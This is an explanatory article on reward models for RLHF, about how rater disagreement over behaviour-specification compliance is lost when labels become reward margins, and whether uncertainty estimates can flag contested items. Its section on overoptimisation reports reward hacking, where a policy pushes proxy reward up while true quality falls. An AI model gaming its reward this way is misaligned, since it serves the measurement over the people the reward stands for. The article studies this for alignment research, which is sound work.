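# Reward model uncertainty where raters disagree, and whether it can limit policy optimization

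## How do conflicting judgments of compliance end up in a training reward?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers fit it to judgments that people or other AI systems make about responses, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments are often about whether a response follows a behavior specification, a written document stating how a model should behave.

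The reward model stands in for the graders because people can't grade every response that a training run produces. It makes mistakes, and training tends to exploit them. One proposed defense is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response and give less reward where the uncertainty is high. But a reward can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few judgments, or because the graders disagree and would continue to. Whether the defense works for disagreement depends first on how much information about the disagreement remains after the judgments are converted into a number.

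Suppose a parent tells a chat assistant that their sixteen-year-old has become withdrawn, and asks how to secretly read the child's private messages. Response A explains how monitoring software works and adds cautions about the law and trust. Response B declines to help with secret monitoring and suggests ways to start a conversation. Ten graders read the specification and both responses, and each marks the response that follows the specification better. Five choose A and five choose B.

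### From a rule to a label

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's behavior specification, the Model Spec, as combining hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, and short worked examples, usually on hard prompts near a decision boundary. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model complies with the spec by writing the plan but violates it by insisting on an ethical justification first. The example illustrates a rule about assuming best intentions, and a grader with that rule in mind will lean toward response A. The document also protects people's privacy, so a grader who starts from the teenager's privacy will lean toward B, and both graders will have read the document correctly.

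A compliance label is one grader's judgment of whether a response follows the specification, or of which of two responses follows it better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI produces such labels for evaluating its models, rather than for training rewards. An AI grader receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that prompt, and returns a score from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five sampled scores and counts a 6 or 7 as compliant. Sampling five times reduces the effect of one grader's inconsistency, but it cannot show whether a different grader would read the rule differently. The final yes-or-no label also omits any spread among the five scores.

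Anyone who turns labels into training data faces a similar choice. The ten labels on the parent's request are tied, so a developer could drop the item, break the tie at random, or keep all ten. If the budget covers only one label per item, the data will show only a preference for A or B, depending on which grader labeled it, and no later stage can recover the split.

### From labels to a score

Suppose the developer keeps all ten. Each label becomes a preference pair: the prompt, the response that the grader chose, and the response that the grader rejected. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write in this form:

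$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and the left side is the probability that a grader prefers A. This probability depends only on the reward margin, $r_A - r_B$. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own. A margin of 0 means a grader is equally likely to prefer either response, and a margin of about 2.2 means nine graders in ten are expected to prefer A.

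Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If the parent's request were the only item in the data, the fit would maximize $5\log\sigma(m) + 5\log\sigma(-m)$ over the margin $m$, which gives $m = 0$. The formula itself can therefore represent an even split, by assigning each label a probability of 1/2.

A real reward model, though, does not fit each item's margin separately. It is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a head that produces one number, and it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The margin on the parent's request therefore also depends on what graders preferred on thousands of other requests. A margin near zero can mean that graders split, that they all found the two responses equally good, or that the training data contained nothing similar, and the margin alone does not show which.

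As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model behind the formula assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. This matters for contested items, those on which competent graders give conflicting compliance labels. A common extension multiplies the margin by a reliability factor for each annotator, so that careless graders can be noisier than careful ones. With positive factors, however, the model still assumes that everyone leans toward the same response. If the fitted margin favors A, the model treats the five graders who put privacy first as unreliable, when in fact they read the document differently.

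### From a score to a policy

Next the developer trains the policy to earn reward. Maximizing reward alone would let the policy drift anywhere the reward model scores highly, including places where the scores are nonsense. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same language model before this stage of training:

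$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts $x$. The weight $\beta$ sets how expensive the movement is. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward. For two responses the constant cancels, and the odds of A against B are the reference odds times $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$.

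Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, a small reward error can greatly change how it answers the parent's request. Suppose half the graders prefer A and half prefer B, and the reference model produces each equally often. With a margin of zero, the optimal policy does too. But suppose the reward model gives A a margin of 0.5 for an unrelated reason, perhaps because graders preferred longer answers on other items. This is a modest error in predicting the graders, since it implies that 62% would choose A, and ten labels are too few to distinguish 62% from 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the policy's odds of producing A rather than B become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, so it chooses A over B more than 99% of the time.

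In practice, developers approximate this solution. An older, widely used method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, bounded steps. Research on reward errors also often discusses two other methods.

Best-of-n selection doesn't train the policy. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. Suppose responses like A always score slightly above refusals like B, and the reference model writes each half the time. With $n = 16$, selection returns a refusal only when all sixteen draws are refusals, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536.

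Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group. The advantage of response $i$, the quantity that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

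Suppose four responses in a group of eight comply and four decline, and every complying response scores 0.5 higher. The advantages are +1 for complying and −1 for declining. A gap of 5 or 0.05 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A tiny margin that the reward model acquired by accident therefore pushes the policy as strongly as a margin on which every grader agreed.

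Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments of quality are expensive to collect, they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to the gold model's labels on synthetic comparisons. They then optimized against only the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

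The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, flattened, and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ described the gold reward well for best-of-n and $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ did so for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight). Larger proxies and more labels made the decline milder. A KL penalty did not noticeably raise the gold reward at a given $d$ and worked much like stopping early.

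This result is the reason to worry about reward errors at all, but it has little bearing on items that raters disagree about. A single gold model produced every label, so there was no disagreement, and the proxies' errors came from limited data and capacity. For the parent's request, it isn't even clear what the gold reward should be.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Model uncertainty, which the technical literature calls epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited data, and more labels would reduce it. For example, if a restaurant that opened last week has one glowing review and one terrible one, nobody knows yet what its average rating will be, but two hundred more reviews will settle it.

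Rater disagreement is variation between graders that remains however many labels a developer collects. For example, some people enjoy fresh coriander and others say it tastes of soap. A survey of ten thousand people would measure the proportions very precisely, but the two groups would still disagree. Researchers often class this variation as aleatoric uncertainty, the term for randomness that belongs to the thing measured.

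The parent's request starts out with both model uncertainty and disagreement among graders. If ten graders split 5 to 5, the share of all competent graders who favor A could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. If a thousand graders split 500 to 500, the plausible range narrows to roughly 47% to 53%. The model uncertainty has nearly vanished, but the disagreement is unchanged. A reward model that has learned this item perfectly would be confident that graders split evenly.

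Disagreement that persists after collecting more labels can still be reduced in other ways. Better training helps if graders are careless, and someone can write a ruling if the specification leaves the case open. The two kinds of uncertainty differ only in whether more labels under the same specification would reduce them.

### How often graders split

This problem would matter little if requests like the parent's were rare. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct measurement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated several hundred thousand requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and collected responses from models including OpenAI's. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the complete Model Spec and decided whether each response complied.

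Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two judges agreed on 72% of responses on average, which is about four tenths of the way from the roughly 52% expected by chance to 100%. The pairwise figures also imply that the judges split two to one on about 42% of responses, since two of the three pairs disagree in every such split.

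Zhang and colleagues checked these splits and report that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversight. In one case, which closely resembles the running example, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the response declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant under a provision that allows polite pushback against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because the Model Spec permits transforming text that the user supplies. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the most responses overall, but no judge was consistently the strictest.

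The rule for combining judges' verdicts greatly affected the measured failure rate. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to flag a response, but in 49.4% when a single judge's flag was enough.

These rates show that three capable judges given the same document often disagree when values conflict. Zhang and colleagues built every scenario to contain such a conflict, so the rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic. People also disagree, both about compliance and in everyday preference labeling.

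In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), three paid annotators judged 60 responses against individual statements from OpenAI's specification. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders beyond chance, was 0.226, −0.023 and 0.014 for the three pairs of annotators. Between the annotators and three AI judges, it ranged from −0.090 to 0.338. *SpecEval* attributes the low values to most responses being compliant, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Two graders who each pass 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time, so kappa can be zero even when raw agreement is high. But a kappa near zero still means that the graders hardly agreed on *which* responses were violations, and a reward model would learn the line between compliance and violation from those labels. With only 60 items, a few verdicts can change kappa substantially, so this is weak evidence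 of how much people disagree.

Several other studies found far more agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who checked responses for one narrowly described violation at a time reached a kappa of 0.76, and people and an AI judge reached 0.71. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports 0.86 between expert annotators and an AI evaluator over 24,720 judgments, each about a single specification. In *SpecAlign* (2026), which generates training pairs from a specification, three raters' labels matched in 95.6% of pairwise comparisons. The gap between these figures and 0.42 probably comes from the task. A narrow criterion leaves less room for interpretation than an entire specification applied to a conflict of values, and a pair written so that one response complies and the other violates is seldom hard to judge.

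Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested how much disagreement they could remove by replacing paragraph-length definitions of harm categories with detailed ones that include explicit rulings on edge cases. The harassment definition runs to over 300 lines. Disagreement between AI models fell by a factor of up to 57, but people benefited less. On non-violent crime, the broadest category, three humans reading the detailed definition did not all agree on the label for 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI judges. Some of the human disagreements were mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a neighboring category and stopping there.

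Much of the measured disagreement reflects gaps in the rulebook, which developers should close where they can. But some of it arises because people want different things from an answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what a good answer to value-sensitive prompts should contain. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. A longer rulebook could settle which criterion applies, but only by overruling some of the people asked.

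Judges can also agree on a bad label. In one of the SpecEval prompts, a user's friend lies unconscious beside a pool and the user asks for CPR steps. Every AI judge labeled responses non-compliant if they gave the steps, because the relevant statement called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues consider that statement badly worded. A reward model fitted to those labels would have no disagreement to detect and would steer the policy away from explaining CPR.

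### When the specification changes

Each of these labels applies to a particular version of a document. OpenAI says that one of its usual reasons for revising the Model Spec is that reasonable readers resolve an ambiguity differently, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind the revisions. In the most recent large revision, on October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also removed most of the style rules.

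Style rules can decide a compliance label. Under the April 2025 version, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long and free of preaching. Response B declines and then spends a paragraph advising the parent, so a grader using that version could fail it without having any view about teenagers and privacy. If the developer retires the rule, that objection disappears, and the 5 to 5 split might become 3 to 7 even though nobody has changed their mind about the request. A reward model fitted to the earlier labels will keep scoring responses by them until someone relabels the data and refits the model.

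## What reward does an ordinary reward model give when raters split?

Of the ten labels for the parent's request, five favor explaining the monitoring software (response A) and five favor declining (response B). The two responses' rewards depend on how the developer records those labels and on what the reward model has learned from every other item. The effect of recording is easier to see with an uneven split, so suppose one grader switches to A, which then wins 6 to 4.

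### Three ways to record a split

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes majority voting as the standard approach when raters disagree. A 6 to 4 split then becomes a single record that A beat B, the same record a 10 to 0 vote would produce. If this were the only item, fitting would maximize $\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin of A's reward over B's. That expression keeps rising as $m$ grows, so no finite margin maximizes it, and only the other items and the end of training limit the margin.

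A developer can instead keep every label. When $k$ of $n$ raters prefer A, fitting maximizes

$$k\log\sigma(m) + (n-k)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and setting the derivative, $k - n\,\sigma(m)$, to zero gives $\sigma(m) = k/n$, or

$$m = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$$

For the 6 to 4 split, the optimal difference in reward between the two responses is $\ln(6/4)$, about 0.41. Training on one record with the target 0.6, called a soft label, has the same optimum. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because the share of votes estimates a label's probability far better than one annotator's vote does.

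The cheapest option is to pay for one rater per item, which turns a coin toss into a recorded fact.

| Treatment | 5 to 5 | 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No winner: item dropped, or tie broken at random | Full win for A, with no finite best margin |
| Every label kept | Margin 0 | Margin 0.41 |
| One rater per item | Full win for A or for B, equally likely | Full win for A (60% chance) or for B (40%) |

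Over many similar items, using one rater per item distorts the fitted margin less than majority vote does. Suppose the data contain thousands of requests like the parent's, 60% of all competent graders favor the A-type response on each, and the model gives all of them the same margin. Each record shows only one rater's choice, but about 60% of the records favor A, so the fitted margin comes out near 0.41, the same as with soft labels.

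When training labels are majority votes, collecting more votes per item widens the reward model's margin on a contested item, even though the raters are as divided as before. A panel of ten drawn from that population gives A a majority 63% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and gives B a majority 17% of the time. With ties dropped, A wins 79% of the records, and the margin rises to 1.34. With panels of a hundred, it would rise to about 4.

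Soft labels avoid this, but as Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. The margin measures the share of raters who prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. If all ten raters slightly prefer A, the margin is larger than if they split 6 to 4 over a difference that matters a great deal to all of them.

A correct margin also doesn't ensure that the policy matches the graders' split. With the same reference model and KL weight as in the earlier example ($\beta = 0.1$), a margin of $\ln(6/4)$ gives the optimal policy odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, in favor of A. It would produce A 98% of the time, even though four in ten graders preferred B. It would match the graders' 60% preference for A only at $\beta = 1$.

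### How other items set the margin

This arithmetic assumes that training can set the margin for one kind of item freely, but the model's shared parameters usually prevent that. In Fang and colleagues' design, a language model converts each prompt and response into a list of features, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of those features. The margin on the parent's request is therefore the weighted sum of the differences between A's features and B's.

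In the simplest case, the responses differ in a single feature, which marks whether a response does what the user asked, and only response A has it. The data might also contain 1,000 other pairs that differ in the same way, with one label each. If the rater chose the response that did as asked in 800 of them, the margin that best fits those pairs is $\ln(800/200)$, or 1.39. Adding the ten labels on the parent's request, split 5 to 5, changes the margin to $\ln(805/205)$, or 1.37. The model still predicts that about 80% of raters will prefer A, even though the developer kept all ten labels and they split evenly.

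A real reward model has thousands of features, and it could learn one that detects requests to spy on a relative and offsets the general preference for compliance. Learning that feature requires enough examples of such requests, and contested items of any particular kind may be rare. Without enough examples, the model rewards compliance with the parent's request as it would for similar ordinary requests.

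### Measured rewards on split pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real data to test how reward models score responses that raters disagree about. (This is not the Zhang group that stress-tested the Model Spec.) They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the samples with high disagreement.

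A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. In 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

To find out why, three of the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

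| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

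The parent's request would fall under comply versus refuse, which is one of the rarest causes of disagreement here. In one MultiPref example, a user is designing a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response declines while the other complies. Most of the other splits concern length and layout, which limits how far the results below apply to disputes about a behavior specification.

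The researchers then trained ordinary reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and ran them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. For each pair, they computed the model's predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was, if anything, slightly more confident on pairs where annotators diverged. Its predicted probability averaged 0.786 on pairs where they agreed and 0.798 on pairs where they diverged, which correspond to margins of roughly 1.3 and 1.4.

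Keeping every label made the model less confident everywhere. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. But Zhang and colleagues report that the model still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones. Although the formula for a single item implies a smaller margin wherever raters split, the model mostly learned a smaller margin in general.

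*Diverging Preferences* also reports a partial exception, a reward model that predicts the 1 to 5 score directly instead of learning from comparisons. Trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, it separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. Its gap was therefore somewhat smaller when annotators diverged than when they agreed, but still larger than on ties. Direct scoring can also hide a split, because a response that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 averages 3, the same as one that everyone rates 3.

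The causes in the table suggest why the models favor one response so strongly. Verbosity and format are easy to detect and recur in thousands of other pairs, so a reward model can learn a strong general preference for, say, longer answers. It would then apply that preference even to pairs where annotators disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the one-feature example above works the same way.

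### Whether the margin reveals the split

A developer might still hope to use small margins as a warning sign. The usual measure of such a sign is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

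Using small margins to flag pairs with significant divergence worked slightly worse than chance for every ordinary model. The models that the researchers trained themselves scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they learned from majority labels or from every label. Two much larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, did no better. Skywork (27 billion parameters) scored 0.49, and Nemotron (70 billion) scored 0.40. Flagging Nemotron's large margins instead would raise its score to 0.60, but a developer couldn't count on that for a new dataset, and the same reversal would gain almost nothing for Skywork.

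Models that output a spread were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. A Gaussian reward model, which gives each response a mean and a variance, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when it learned from the full distribution of annotators' labels. A model that predicts the whole distribution of 1 to 5 scores, and flags responses likely to attract both 1s and 5s, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models predicted which response annotators prefer about as accurately as the ordinary ones. But a score of 0.65 means that if one contested pair and one agreed pair are drawn at random, the model still rates the agreed pair as more contested 35 times in 100.

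*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similarly weak signal outside reward modeling, in classifiers trained to detect sexism in Arabic comments. The ones trained on soft labels ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones, but their AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency baseline. Learning from disagreement mainly moved predictions toward the middle of the scale, closer to the annotators on contested comments and further from them on clear ones. The reward models trained on every MultiPref label show the same overall shift.

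### When an AI judge supplies the label

Many training pipelines use AI judges in place of some or all human raters, and a judge can remove a split before the data reaches the reward model. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used prompt for comparing chat responses and counted how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref, it picked one for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs where raters agreed (64.6%).

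When raters disagreed on a MultiPref pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time, lost 18% and tied in the rest. The researchers also used their model for predicting the spread of ratings to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts where AI judges score the responses. In 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21.

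Judges also preferred some refusals to others. A refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help beat one that didn't 77% of the time, and refusals that proposed a solution won 74% of the time. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22% of the time. Response B is the kind of refusal that judges like, because it suggests how the parent could start a conversation, but it would probably still lose to response A.

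This lean is harder to correct than random errors in single-rater labels, which cancel over many items. If a judge leans the same way on every item, more data will only confirm the resulting margin. A reward model fitted to the comply-versus-refuse verdicts, leaving out ties, would learn a margin of about $\ln(68/18)$, or 1.3, on requests where people were divided. Keeping every label wouldn't help, because repeated calls to the same judge would mostly repeat the lean.

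Whether judges lean toward compliance probably depends on their instructions. These judges compared general quality and had no behavior specification. In the CPR example from *SpecEval*, judges with a specification all marked down the responses that gave the steps. A specification may therefore lead judges to favor whatever its wording supports instead of compliance.

### Whether the splits are just errors

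Majority vote is defensible if every item has a right answer that raters sometimes misjudge. In that case, a 60% majority in a panel of a hundred is strong evidence for A, the 40 dissenters are mistaken, and a full win for A is the correct record. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts this view, in which annotators are noisy sensors of an objective truth, with one in which combining labels is a social choice between people who see things differently. The inflated margins calculated above are a fault only if the disagreement reflects different views rather than rater error.

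The evidence in *Diverging Preferences* points to real disagreement, since errors in a response contributed to only 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators again. A difference in length, for example, could lead two annotators to disagree, but an annotator who chose the longer answer might also choose the shorter one a week later.

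Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labels often record something other than a genuine preference. Drawing on decades of survey research, they describe three alternatives. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A measurement artifact reflects confusion or carelessness.

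Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which some annotators happened to rate the same exchange more than once. The researchers collected 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

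These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. They also vary with content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, but none of the four value-laden cases were, and three of those four were constructed preferences. The parent's request is value-laden, so if its graders rate it inconsistently, the more likely reason is that they think of privacy one day and the child's safety another.

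Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. If that figure holds up, many apparent verdicts, and presumably many apparent splits, would depend on which raters were careless.

The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful when most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues' headline figure of 18.7% could be both sets of reversals added together (28 of 150), or it could be the 17 reversals alone if the simulation covered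 only about 91 prompts. If it is the sum, the effect of filtering out less consistent raters is well below what their paper states.

Some verdicts would flip under any filter, because verdicts on prompts near the midpoint change easily. Keeping only the *less* consistent raters also flipped 11 verdicts. A comparison with random halves of the raters would separate the effect of inconsistency from this sensitivity, but the analysis compares each half only with the full pool.

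Filtering raters by this measure of inconsistency may also remove discerning ratings along with noisy ones. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the measure divides the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. A high ratio is meant to indicate unstable judgment, but it can also reflect real differences between prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from benign to plainly harmful. A careful rater who gives a low score to a harmless question about privacy and a high score to a dangerous one will have a large variance within that theme, while a rater who scores every privacy question at 80 without reading closely will look consistent. This could explain part of the finding that "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

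Better evidence of instability comes from pairs of PluriHarms prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The researchers used only three such pairs and judged for themselves that the wordings were equivalent, but a 100-point swing is still hard to attribute to a settled view.

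At least some of the disagreement in the same dataset is systematic. Li and colleagues found that raters' education, politics and experience of online abuse, and combinations of such traits, predicted their harm ratings. Together these explained only about 7% of the variance, but most of the variance in this design comes from differences between prompts, which raters' traits cannot explain. The rest of the disagreement could come from personal values that nobody measured, or from instability in the ratings.

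The tally alone doesn't show whether graders firmly disagree or are answering at random. Two firm camps of five graders will always split 5 to 5, and ten graders who answer at random will do so about a quarter of the time. The difference hardly matters for the reward on that one item, because neither response is favored in either case and the margin should be near zero. It matters much more when most of the graders who have a preference favor the same response. Suppose four graders firmly prefer B and the other six answer at random. The expected tally is 7 to 3 for B, which gives B a soft-label margin of 0.85, even though everyone with a preference agrees. The developer would do better to remove the six random graders than to treat their answers as a minority opinion.

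A developer can test whether a split reflects real disagreement by showing the same graders the same item again. If the five who chose A choose it again, the disagreement is real. If their choices change, the label depends on wording or mood, and a clearer question may help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that most existing datasets don't reliably record who gave which label, so they can't support this test. New datasets could support it cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

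## Does disagreement inside an ensemble reveal disagreement among raters?

The margin between an ordinary reward model's scores for two responses does not distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they agree on, so a developer needs another signal. The usual candidate is an ensemble of several reward models trained for the same task. Researchers treat the spread of the models' scores as a measure of uncertainty.

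The spread of rewards across an ensemble's members measures how much a reward depends on chance differences in training, such as which labels each member was trained on. It estimates model uncertainty, and it can be close to zero even when raters are evenly split on an item.

### How to build an ensemble

Ensemble members trained on the same data, in the same order and from the same starting values, should be identical, so every ensemble needs a source of variation. Gleave and Irving (2022) used two sources in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They copied a pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a final layer with different random starting values, and fine-tuned each whole network. They also gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability, so each member trained on about half the data.

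Fine-tuning many complete language models is expensive, so in later designs the ensemble members share most of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward heads with a total of only 20,480 parameters. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compare uncertainty methods in *RewardUQ*. They use slightly larger heads on a frozen language model, and they also build ensembles from low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the layers of a shared model. Members that share a pretrained model can also share its errors, and the spread of their scores won't show those errors.

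If member $k$ of $K$ gives a response the reward $r_k$, and $\bar r$ is the average, the uncertainty is the standard deviation

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

Small heads trained on the same features can end up nearly identical, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting point. The spread among the heads therefore depends partly on how strong the developer makes that penalty.

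They add another penalty to keep rewards centered on zero. The Bradley-Terry model uses only margins, so one member could score both responses to the parent's request at 3 and another could score both at −1. Both members predict an even split, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2.8, while the margin has a standard deviation of zero. The calculations below use the margin because it is what matters when comparing two responses.

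If the data hold only one label for the parent's request, training the ensemble members from different starting values or on resampled data can't recover how the graders split, because no member is trained on the other graders' choices.

### Many labels, one margin

Suppose ten thousand graders label the parent's request and split 5,000 to 5,000. The best-fitting margin is zero, and every member flexible enough to fit the item will learn it. Even if each member trains on a different random half of the labels, the share favoring A will usually stay within one percentage point of 50%, which puts the margins within about 0.04 of zero. The spread across members is nearly zero because they have all correctly learned the even split among graders.

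Two responses may differ in quality even when every member of an ensemble predicts a margin near zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. In its model, raters' log-odds of choosing a response are its true margin over the other response multiplied by an attention factor, plus any default tendency. With a true margin of 2, an attention factor of 0.1 and no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.2, so only 55% of raters choose the better response. An ensemble trained on plenty of such labels will predict a margin of 0.2 with almost no spread, and more labels from equally inattentive raters won't move that prediction toward 2.

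### Why a contested item can look more certain

With fewer labels the members do differ, though not necessarily most on the contested items. Suppose $n$ raters independently label one item, each preferring A with probability $p$. The observed share $\hat p$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The fitted margin is $\hat m = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$, which changes by about $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ for each unit change in $\hat p$. Squaring that slope and multiplying by the variance of the share gives

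$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat m) \approx \frac{1}{p^2(1-p)^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

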